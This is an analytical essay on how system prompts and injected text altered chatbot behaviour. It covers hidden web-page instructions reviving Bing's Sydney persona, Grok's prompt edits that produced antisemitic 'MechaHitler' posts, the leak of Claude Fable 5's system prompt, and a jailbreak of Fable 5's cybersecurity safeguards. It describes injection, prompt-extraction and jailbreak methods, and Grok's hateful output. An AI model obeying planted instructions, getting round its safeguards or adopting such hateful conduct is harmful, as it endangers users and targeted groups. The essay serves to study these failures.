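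But the page could also have worked by giving the model a part to play, much as a system prompt can make a model talk like a pirate. By April the press had described Sydney at length, and a capable model can imitate a character it has never been. In August 2024 a user got Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with no connection to Bing, to produce a rant in Sydney's style. Neither Giardina's site nor a chat in the sidebar could show whether the model had recovered the persona or was imitating it well. Loading Claude Fable 5's leaked system prompt into another model would later raise a similar question.

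Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, described the persona as a setting the company had "dialed down". Gizmodo quotes Scott as hoping to let each user write a small piece of the metaprompt as standing instructions, which might let users who missed Sydney bring it back. This plan would make sense only if text alone could produce the persona, whatever its origin.

### What Microsoft changed and how well it worked

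Many testers disliked the cap, and Microsoft soon began to loosen it. It first raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, Neowin reported in *Microsoft expands new Bing chat limits, with major improvements coming Thursday*. In March it raised them from 10 per session and 120 per day to 15 and 150, according to Microsoft's *Bing Preview Release Notes*. By June users had 30 turns per session.

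Meanwhile Microsoft let users choose among three tones, from short and search-focused to longer and more descriptive. The assistant also began to end conversations when users asked about its feelings. To test the assistant, Microsoft had a second model hold simulated conversations with it and used GPT-4 to label the harmful ones, after checking GPT-4's labels against human labels. Microsoft also developed measures of how often jailbreaks succeeded.

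These changes probably helped ordinary users. Microsoft had first reported trouble at fifteen turns, and it is unlikely to have allowed thirty if the February behaviour had still been common. But its account of the testing gives no failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much the cap, the metaprompt, the classifiers and changes to the model each contributed.

The defenses worked much less well against text on web pages. Greshake and colleagues had told Microsoft and OpenAI about the weakness, and their paper first appeared in February, but Giardina's page still worked about two months later. Greshake and colleagues also warned that a filter built on an instruction-following model might itself obey the hidden text, and they doubted that a complete fix would come soon.

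In February 2024, users again got the assistant, by then renamed Copilot, to threaten people in a way that many recognised as Sydney's. Microsoft replied that these users had deliberately tried to bypass its filters and that people using the service as intended would not see such responses. That may be a fair answer about users who type such prompts themselves, but it does not cover someone who asks for a summary of a web page containing a stranger's instructions, because that person is using the service as intended.

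## Grok, 2025: conduct changed by a few lines of the system prompt

The text that brought back Sydney came from a stranger's web page. In 2025 the chatbot Grok twice misbehaved much more seriously, and both times its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, traced the behavior to instructions inside its own system. Grok has an account on X, Musk's social network, where anyone can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply. xAI writes the system prompt for those replies and can change it at any time.

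In a smaller incident in February, users noticed a new line in the prompt directing Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin of xAI said the company removed the line as soon as people pointed it out, Fortune (2025) reported. He said an employee had made the change without asking anyone. Users could find the line because xAI did not try to keep Grok's prompt secret.

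### May: an edit at 3:15 in the morning

On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The phrase refers to a claim that white farmers there are the targets of racial killings. When one user wanted to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary, Grok went on to discuss farm murders and an anti-apartheid song, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The replies stopped within a few hours.

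xAI announced the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made it had got around xAI's review process, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. xAI did not name the person or explain how the change was made, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Grok did produce a version of the instruction when users asked, but xAI never confirmed the wording as Microsoft had confirmed Bing's.

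The explanation is still plausible. A prompt edit takes effect at once, applies to every conversation and stops working when someone deletes it, which fits what users saw. It could also explain why the remarks appeared in odd places. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, quoted in 404 Media's *Why did Grok start talking about white genocide*, said models can react unpredictably to hidden instructions that conflict with others they have received.

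xAI promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review and to set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It also undertook to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on "every prompt change", as IT-Online reported. xAI describes the resulting collection as covering both its chat assistant and the @grok bot.

### July: sixteen hours

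On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". That weekend, xAI added instructions to the published prompt, according to PolitiFact. Grok was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that by Tuesday, July 8, the bot was calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character, and had accused a woman in a screenshot of celebrating the deaths of white children in a flood. It also praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks about people's surnames.

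Many people, including Willison, guessed that the new line about political incorrectness was to blame, and xAI soon deleted it. But on July 12 xAI gave a detailed account that blamed other text, which the site *Groks instructies* has reposted in full. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI had updated code that ran before the bot's model. The update mistakenly added old, "deprecated" instructions to what the model received.

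To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see which ones matter, and identified three instructions. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. In xAI's view, these instructions led the bot to put engaging the user ahead of its other values and to adopt whatever leanings a thread already had, including hate speech.

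xAI turned the bot off on X at about 3:13 p.m. on July 8, some 16 hours after the update. It then deleted the added instructions, rewrote the code and ran simulations of the threads that had set off the worst replies. It described the faulty update as "independent of the underlying language model" and said that no other service using a Grok model had been affected.

The mechanism is plausible because an instruction to match the tone of a hateful post competes directly with any training to refuse hateful requests. The attacks that Wei and colleagues tested relied on a similar conflict, although in those the user wrote the competing instruction, which in Grok's case came from the developer's own software.

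### Whether the prompt can be the whole cause

There is good evidence that a few lines of the system prompt can change Grok's answers to political questions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a test in which Times reporters put 41 survey questions to Grok through xAI's API, each time with a system prompt that xAI had used at some point. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to say under the May 16 prompt, but under the July 6 prompt it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. A version for businesses that lacks xAI's editorial instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

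In the same test, xAI's updates had moved the answers to more than half the questions to the right by July 11, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times report quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). If xAI wanted a consistent shift, its prompts did not produce one. Survey questions are also a much milder test than the hostile threads on X where the bot's worst replies appeared.

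Several people doubted that a prompt could account for those replies. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who had worked at Twitter, said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was a more likely explanation. He compared relying on one system prompt to hold back Nazi rhetoric to attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. The blogger Zvi, in *No, Grok, No*, was very confident that adding the line about political incorrectness to the prompt of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar. The programmer Ian Bicking made the same objection to Willison, who conceded that if the prompt was responsible, xAI's approach to safety must be much looser than its competitors'.

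All of them were responding to the published line, before xAI had named the others. An instruction to copy a thread's tone is a much better explanation for praise of Hitler than permission to make well-supported claims. xAI's later choices suggest that it believed this too. Grok 4, the new model it launched that week, had a similar permission in its prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. By July 15, xAI had also put the permission back into the public bot's prompt. Bicking's objection still holds after the correction, though, because a model with firm refusal training should copy a thread's slang without copying its antisemitism.

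The obvious way to settle this would be to test the blamed lines on another company's model, but nobody appears to have published such a test. The closest is a demonstration by the CNN correspondent Hadas Gold, described in Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt ‘White Nationalist Tone’ During Experiment*. Gold asked Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT whether people should be careful around Jews, and all three gave ordinary, non-hateful answers. When she asked for the answer in a white nationalist tone, Gemini and ChatGPT refused but Grok complied. This was a single request typed by a user, and far more explicit than anything in xAI's list, but it does suggest that Grok's training left it readier than the other two to adopt a hateful tone on instruction.

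Zvi noted that, by all reports, Grok behaved normally in a private chat tab while the public bot on X did not. If both ran on the same weights, the difference must have come from the prompt and the posts the public bot was reading. But outsiders could not confirm that the weights were the same. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read repeats a suggestion that xAI had quietly put Grok 4 on X before its launch. The evidence for this is thin. The public bot had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as if it were Musk, and Grok 4 turned out to look up Musk's opinions before giving its own.

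Fine-tuning is another possible cause. The American Prospect (2025) points to research in which models trained to write insecure code also began praising Hitler, so training aimed at Grok's politics could have had unintended side effects. CBS News cites a Business Insider investigation which found that xAI had told the people rating Grok's answers for training to look for "woke ideology". There is no direct evidence that fine-tuning produced MechaHitler, and it alone would not explain why the trouble flared up within hours of a software update.

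### What the weights already held

None of the instructions xAI listed mentions Hitler, Jews or surnames. The bot must have got that material from its training or from the posts and search results it was reading. Even to continue a hateful thread fluently, it needed some training on similar writing. Messing said that, in general, a model trained without any antisemitic writing probably would not produce it.

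Other models can produce similar output. *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023) tested Google's PaLM 2 and a range of other models, and found antisemitic and racist output from several of them, including calls to deport or exterminate Jews. It concluded that the models' training data probably contained a good deal of such content. Each model also refused at least one request, which showed some ability to decline, and two resisted the test altogether. A model trained on large amounts of internet text can usually write antisemitic abuse unless something stops it.

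Most likely, the stray instructions triggered the July posts and weak safeguards elsewhere let them through. On the day of the posts, Grok's account announced that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". That sounds like an output filter, which would mean that Grok previously had no such filter or one that did not work. The instructions changed Grok's persona and its willingness to write abuse, but gave it no new capability.

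### What xAI has left unverified

xAI did not publish the results of its ablations, so outsiders have to take its word for which lines mattered and how much. They also cannot tell whether the blamed lines acted alone or together with the published ones, which were in force for at least part of the same period.

The word "deprecated" implies that xAI had once used these instructions, or at least meant to. If the bot had run on them before without calling itself MechaHitler, something else must have changed since, perhaps the model. xAI's statement that the update was independent of the model does not rule this out, because it covers only the update, not whatever Musk had announced on July 4. xAI also said that it tested the bot's prompt before each release against the kinds of users found on X, but it did not explain why those tests did not stop the July 7 update.

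The timing may not fit perfectly either. In Zvi's account of the holiday weekend, Grok wrote about Jewish executives and subversion in Hollywood before the openly Nazi posts. Any such reply from before 11 p.m. on July 7 falls outside the 16 hours and must have another cause, and the published prompt is the obvious candidate.

Users also played some part. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and later blamed a "system prompt regression" that let people manipulate it, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*. Posts on X can contain text that readers do not see, so readers cannot be sure from a screenshot what the bot was responding to. In February, Willison had described a case of indirect prompt injection in which a planted post changed Grok 3's answers whenever someone used a certain keyword. Similar planted text may have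 contributed to some of the July examples, but xAI said its own instructions had made the bot easier to steer.

The text blamed for Grok's conduct is absent from the history of xAI's published prompts, as Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, so the public could see what the company chose to upload but not everything the bot received. Willison recommended updating the published prompts automatically with every change. In April 2026 he called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products, apparently no longer counting xAI.

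### Quick to repair and quick to undo

Developers can change a model's behaviour quickly through its prompt. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's capabilities and dangers, told Fortune (2025) that a new system prompt can do this without a full update of the model. xAI used this method again a week after the MechaHitler posts. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web, found the jokes about MechaHitler and sometimes answered "Hitler". When asked for its opinion on an issue, it searched for Musk's views. Willison (2025) reported on July 15 that xAI had dealt with both faults by adding a few sentences to the prompts. Retraining the model would have taken far more time and money. However, the new sentences were only instructions, and xAI soon had to extend one of them.

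A quick repair also depends on knowing the cause. In July, xAI noticed the bad replies in the morning but did not stop them until the afternoon, when it switched the bot off. It deleted the faulty instructions only after tracing the replies to them.

The same speed helps anyone who can edit the prompt, with or without permission. One employee edited it in February, an unnamed person did so in May despite a review process, and old code altered it in July without anyone intending it. Nobody had to find a clever wording or get past refusal training, as an outside attacker would. An operator that keeps a restriction in the prompt therefore has to guard the prompt as carefully as any other critical software, with enforced review, a record of what the model received, and tests after every change to the surrounding code. Refusal training is harder to remove by accident, since even the brief fine-tuning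 that Qi and colleagues used on Llama required control of the weights.

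## Claude Fable 5's leaked system prompt, loaded into another model

In the Grok incidents, the changed instructions were still used with the model they were written for. In June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 was offline but a copy of its hidden system prompt was on GitHub, the developer Jamieson O'Reilly gave that prompt to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that was still available. By June 14, a headline said that one line of code had revived Fable 5.

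### The leak

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Within a day Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaking new models, posted a file on GitHub and described it as the model's system prompt. According to *仅一行代码，Fable 5复活了！* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the file had about 120,000 characters in 1,585 lines. It contained 72 named sections and definitions of 18 tools, which tell a model what outside programs, such as a web search, do and how to call them.

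Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a page of the company's developer documentation, gives a chat prompt for Fable 5 dated June 9 and about 22,000 characters long. It covers the model's tone, formatting and refusals, among many other topics. The leaked file presumably includes this text, in which case a little under a fifth of the file was already public.

Breunig (2026), in *How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior*, points out that many products assemble the prompt from pieces chosen for the task, so an extracted copy records only what the model received in one session.

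### One landing page in two windows

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on June 12 to comply with US export controls that followed a reported bypass of the model's safeguards. O'Reilly wanted to know how much of Fable 5's "personality" came from the system prompt and how much from the model itself.

O'Reilly ran Opus 4.8 in two windows. In one, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, used the leaked file as its system prompt. The other ran Opus 4.8 unmodified. O'Reilly asked both to make a landing page (the first page a visitor sees) in a modern Apple style, then compared the results by eye.

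The two pages looked very different. 新智元 lists differences in branding, the tone of the copy, layout and overall feel. One page resembled a generic template, while the outlet thought the other had Fable 5's taste. O'Reilly remarked that the same intelligence had produced two different species. 新智元 went further, calling the result a "lightweight" Fable 5 and suggesting that the leaked text had made Opus 4.8 smarter. The "one line" in its headline was the command that started the left window and loaded the 1,585-line text.

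### What could have changed the page

The comparison suggests that a long system prompt can change how a web page looks and reads, but it is much weaker evidence about which part of the prompt did so or whether the new page was better. It used one task and one page from each window, and O'Reilly knew which was which. Some of the difference may have been due to chance, since a model's output varies between runs. In *Claude Fable 5*, a blogger's test of both models, Opus 4.8 got the same percentage calculation right twice and wrong once (3h4x, 2026).

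The prompt may not have been the only difference between the two windows. Claude Code's requests for confirmation were switched off in the left window, but 新智元 does not say whether they were off in the right one. An assistant that never stops for approval might take more steps before it finishes, such as checking the page and revising it.

The right window presumably had Claude Code's usual system prompt. AlphaSignal's *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents* says the leaked text appears to describe Anthropic's chat app, so O'Reilly was probably comparing a chat assistant's prompt with a programming tool's. The page might have changed just as much with Opus 4.8's own chat prompt in the left window. A user's comparison of the two chat prompts, Diffchecker's *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, counts 142 removals and 132 additions.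 O'Reilly's test could not separate the effect of those edits from the effect of leaving out Claude Code's prompt.

The published part of Fable 5's prompt has no guidance on how a web page should look. It contains instructions to use a warm tone and only as much formatting as is needed for clarity. If specific lines did shape the layout, they must have been in the part Anthropic had not published.

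### Why no suppressed capability came back

Anthropic had never stopped either model from making landing pages, so this task could not show whether a prompt restores something suppressed.

Fable 5 is a stronger model than Opus 4.8, and reviving it would have meant closing the gap between them. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software, Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%, according to figures R&D World (2026) collected. The gap was much smaller on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer, where Fable 5 scored 85.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%.

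3h4x ran the reverse of O'Reilly's comparison by keeping the prompt the same and changing the model. Each model attempted ten short tasks three times, and a program marked the answers. Fable 5 got all 30 right and Opus 4.8 got 22. In four of its eight failures, Opus 4.8 gave the correct answer but put a line of commentary before it, although the request was for the answer alone. A better prompt might fix that. The other four answers were wrong, including three on an altered version of the famous bat-and-ball price puzzle, where Opus 4.8 gave the answer to the original every time. The sample is small, but it shows the kind of difference that the leaked text would have had to remove.

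A prompt can give a model new facts and a different name. Anthropic's official prompt for a later model, Claude Opus 5, briefly describes Fable 5's suspension. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Opus 5 can know about the suspension only from the prompt, because its training data ended before the suspension. Fable 5's published prompt identifies the model as Claude Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 would probably introduce itself that way after reading the same lines. But neither a fact nor a name would make Opus 4.8 better at fixing software. The prompt's 18 tool definitions only describe programs, and loading them as text does not connect those programs to the model.

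The prompt was even less likely to restore the abilities that Anthropic did hold back, mainly in cybersecurity and biology. *Behold Mythos!* explains that when Fable 5's classifiers blocked such a request, the system could be set either to refuse it or to pass it to Opus 4.8. O'Reilly had therefore loaded the prompt into Opus 4.8, the model that Anthropic trusted with requests it would not let Fable 5 answer. The published prompt also contains restrictions, including a ban on writing malicious code even for education, so loading it should, if anything, make Opus 4.8 refuse more.

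### How much of the personality was in the prompt

O'Reilly's own question was better than the headline, and other evidence bears on it.

Breunig and a co-author swapped prompts more carefully in February 2026. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 inside Claude Code on questions from SWE-bench Pro, once with Claude Code's own prompt and once with the prompt from OpenAI's Codex. With the Codex prompt, the model read the documentation thoroughly and then wrote its solution all at once, while with Claude Code's prompt it tried something, saw what broke and fixed it. The pattern held across many problems, but every combination of model and prompt solved the questions.

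Breunig concludes that the model sets a ceiling on performance and the prompt determines whether the model reaches it. That may well be true, but this experiment can't show it, because every combination of model and prompt solved the questions. The experiment does show that a prompt can change how a model works without changing whether it succeeds, which fits what happened to O'Reilly's landing page.

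A prompt can even determine the details of an answer. The prompt for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, contains an example in which a parent wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. In the sample answer, the model declines because the description fits the copyrighted character Sonic, and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) reports typing in the parent's request and getting nearly the same reply, followed by a drawing of the axolotl.

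But some of Claude's character comes from training. Willison (2025) reported that Richard Weiss had got an earlier model, Claude 4.5 Opus, to recite a 14,000-token document that the model called its "soul overview". Weiss regenerated the text ten times, and the only change was one dropped parenthetical. Anthropic had apparently used the document to train the model's personality rather than putting it in the system prompt. If Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 in a similar way, much of Claude's usual manner would have been present in both of O'Reilly's windows.

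The boundary also moves from one version to the next. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, describes how Anthropic trains a habit out of a model and then drops the matching instruction from the prompt. Sometimes the habit returns and Anthropic puts the instruction back, as with the overuse of "honestly". More serious faults can also be handled first in the prompt and later in training. Anthropic wrote in its system card, a report on the model's safety testing, that updates to the chat prompt had largely dealt with some child-safety issues and that it was working on them in training for future models. The answer to O'Reilly's question therefore depends on the trait and the version of the model.

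### A harmless test

Fable 5 came back on July 1, so researchers could have settled the question by testing the models on ordinary tasks. They would have needed to run all four combinations of the two models and two chat prompts in the same software, with the same tools and confirmation settings. A third prompt, equally long but written for an unrelated product, would have shown how much any long text changes the results.

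For capability, a program should be able to check the answers, as in the test by 3h4x. If S(m, p) is the average score of model *m* with prompt *p*, the share of the gap that the prompt closes is

r = [S(Opus, Fable prompt) − S(Opus, Opus prompt)] / [S(Fable, Fable prompt) − S(Opus, Opus prompt)]

An *r* near 0 would mean that Fable 5's advantage stayed in its weights, while a value near 1 would mean that text alone transferred it. Suppose Fable 5 scored 30 and Opus 4.8 scored 22, each with its own prompt. If Opus 4.8 then scored 24 with Fable 5's prompt, *r* would be 0.25.

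On SWE-bench Pro, a quarter of the gap is less than three percentage points, and ten tasks would be far too few to detect an effect of that size. By a rough calculation, detecting it would take more than 2,000 attempts with each prompt, or somewhat fewer if the researchers compared results task by task.

They would also have to leave out any task that Fable 5's classifiers passed to Opus 4.8, or they would be comparing Opus 4.8 with itself. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log entry, not in the response. The evaluators therefore compared the models separately on tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone.

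To test personality, each combination of model and prompt could produce fifty landing pages and fifty everyday letters. Judges who did not know which combination produced each piece would try to pick out Fable 5's work. If they chose Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's prompt as often as the real Fable 5, and seldom chose Opus 4.8 with its own prompt, then most of the visible personality came from the prompt.

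### Whether the prompt needs to be secret

Even if the leaked text could not revive Fable 5, it might still help someone attack the model. OWASP argues that the real risk comes from what operators put in a system prompt or leave the model to enforce, not from disclosure of the prompt itself. In one of its scenarios, a prompt contains the login details for a tool, and an attacker who reads the prompt uses them elsewhere.

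MITRE, by contrast, treats a leak as preparation for an attack, and another of OWASP's scenarios supports this view. In it, an attacker extracts a prompt that forbids several kinds of output, then writes an injection aimed at those rules.

A system prompt can reveal a model's bad habits as well as its rules. Developers often correct these habits with short instructions, which accumulate as patches. nilenso's *Weird system prompt artefacts* (2026) describes such patches in several programming tools, with guesses about which fault each was meant to fix. An attacker could read a prompt the same way to look for behaviour that training had not fully corrected.

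Anthropic's published prompt for Fable 5 contains a similar argument. When the model refuses a request on child-safety grounds, it is supposed to state the principle but not the cues that led it to refuse, because explaining where the line is would teach people to word their requests around it. Yet Anthropic publishes this rule. It presumably thinks general rules reveal less than an explanation of a particular refusal.

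Knowing a prompt's exact wording helps an attacker when a written rule is the only barrier, but it helps much less against a classifier. Fable 5's published prompt lists the reminders that Anthropic may send the model when a classifier is triggered, but not what triggers it. MITRE's concern therefore applies most to operators who, against OWASP's advice, use the prompt as a security control.

### What Anthropic publishes

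Anthropic publishes current and earlier prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps, but not those for Claude Code or Cowork, its tool for office tasks. The published prompts are incomplete. The one for Fable 5.1 does not mention the model's tool for ending abusive conversations, but when Willison asked the model about the tool, its reply described detailed rules for using it and attributed them to blocks of text added for each enabled feature. A model's account of its own prompt can be wrong, but this one is consistent with the size of the leaked prompts.

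| Model | Published chat prompt | Leaked text | Tools in the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (June) | about 22,000 characters | about 120,000 | 18 |
| Fable 5.1 (September) | about 27,000 | over 275,000 | 46 |
| Fable 5.2 (November) | 31,881 | 953,659 | 128 |

*Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (新智元, 2026) reports Pliny's claim that the official text was only 10% of Fable 5.1's full prompt. *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (新智元, 2026) puts the share for Fable 5.2 at under 3.4%. The second figure is misleading because it compares a published prompt for the chat apps with a leaked one from Claude Code. 新智元's claim that the prompt grew almost eightfold in five months has the same problem, since the June leak appears to describe the chat app.

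Most of the Fable 5.2 leak is reference material. Tool definitions take up about 330,000 characters, and another 428,000 go to 44 manuals for tasks such as filing expense claims or phoning a restaurant to book a table. The rules on behaviour, memory and safety come to about 196,000 characters, roughly six times the length of the published chat prompt. According to one line, Anthropic weakened one of the model's abilities in training. The prompt instructs the model to doubt its judgement on tasks that involve this ability and to consult outside documentation.

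Stronger models do not necessarily need more instructions, despite this growth. Anthropic cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80% because Fable-class models "want a smaller system prompt", as one of its staff said in The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*. The cut presumably applied to the core instructions, not the tool definitions and manuals.

Anthropic would struggle to keep Claude Code's text secret even if it tried harder. Pliny posted the Fable 5.2 prompt little more than two hours after the model's release. In March 2026, the company had accidentally released Claude Code's source code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). It withdrew the files promptly, but people had already copied the code, which ran to more than 512,000 lines, over 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*. Anthropic blamed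 human error and said that no customer data was exposed.

Publishing system prompts lets outsiders see what changes between versions. Fable 5.1's prompt dropped an instruction not to encourage people to rely too much on Claude. Breunig suggested that the instruction had either made conversations end too abruptly or reduced how much people used the product, and he wanted to see the data behind the decision. Willison noticed that a long new ban on reproducing song lyrics appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. Neither could have compared the tool instructions or the rules for Claude Code in this way without leaks.

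## The bypass that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

Fable 5 was offline when O'Reilly loaded its system prompt into another model. The US government had restricted who could use Fable 5 three days after its release, because researchers at Amazon had used prompts to get past some of its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier AI model. The prompts restored very little of what the safeguards blocked. The dispute was over how much a small gap in the safeguards matters when the developer itself considers the model too dangerous to release without them.

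### How Anthropic guarded Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so only safeguards separate the public from Mythos 5's hacking capabilities. Anthropic expected each safeguard to fail sometimes and relied on the combination, an approach called defence in depth. Besides using refusal training and classifiers, it keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse. The fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, cannot complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Anthropic aimed to make any jailbreak either narrow or very hard to find, and to catch the ones that worked.

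Anthropic conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that keeping the data hurt its relations with customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that by September the company was introducing safeguards for businesses. Anthropic said these could protect businesses as well as keeping no data would, while still letting it police misuse.

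Cybersecurity requests are hard to filter because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. In a document published after Fable 5's return, Anthropic divides these requests into four groups. *Prohibited use*, such as writing ransomware, helps attackers far more than defenders. *High-risk dual use* covers breaking into systems and writing exploits, which professionals also do, with permission, to test their clients' security. *Low-risk dual use* includes finding flaws that other models can already find. *Benign use* includes debugging and fixing known flaws. Anthropic wants the classifiers to block all prohibited and high-risk requests and allow benign ones. The classifiers let many low-risk requests through but still block a large fraction.

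Searching code for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) can fall into either dual-use group. It counts as high-risk if other widely available models would miss the flaw, and low-risk otherwise. The two cases will be hard for a classifier to distinguish, since a request to check code may look the same whether the flaw is obvious or obscure.

Anthropic handles such uncertainty with what it calls a safety margin. It sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. An attacker who fools the classifiers slightly then gets answers only to those probably harmless requests.

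Anthropic set a much wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for any of its earlier launches. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected fewer false alarms over time. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that security professionals could not get the model to do basic defensive work and joked about it online the day it was released.

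Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how far past the margin they reach. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers would normally block but that is very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak is the most serious kind. A real attack usually takes several steps, such as finding a flaw, writing an exploit and moving through the victim's network, so someone with a narrow jailbreak needs another jailbreak, or their own skill, for the remaining steps. A universal jailbreak for cybersecurity would come close to turning Fable 5 into Mythos 5.

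### From release to shutdown

Before the launch on June 9, Anthropic's staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the government explicitly approved the release. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said only that officials knew of the plan and did not object.

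Amazon's researchers tested the model that week, found a way past some of its safeguards and told Anthropic. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was among the first companies to get access to Mythos. On June 11 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reports.

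Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details.

The Commerce Department's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without government approval, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

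The bypass may not have been the only reason Fable 5 was taken offline. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. Semafor, cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), reported that the White House also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this suspicion in its conversations about the jailbreak.

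### What the prompts recovered

Amazon would not discuss the finding publicly. A spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share details of those discussions. Public knowledge of the researchers' report comes mostly from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who received a copy from Anthropic.

Anthropic said that Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. In its June 12 statement, the company described the vulnerabilities it had seen as few, minor and previously known. Moussouris, quoted by CyberScoop, also said that the researchers had used open-source code with known flaws. Fable 5 refused at first, and the researchers needed "a multistep and manual process" to get scripts that could test patches.

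The researchers got behaviour that the safeguards were blocking, so this was a jailbreak, however ordinary the result. Moussouris did not regard it as a bypass, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, but that reasoning goes too far.

Anthropic then checked whether weaker models could do the same. Many, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried could produce the demonstration exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model from 2025.

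This comparison, which few jailbreak claims include, is strong evidence that the prompts restored Fable 5's willingness to help rather than a capability special to it. If Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit, the task did not need a Mythos-class model. The attackers may have gained nothing even compared with being blocked by the classifier, since blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could do the same work.

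But the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. Those flaws were already known, so some of the models' training data could have included descriptions of them. The comparison also does not show whether the same technique would have worked on a request to find an obscure flaw that only a Mythos-class model could detect.

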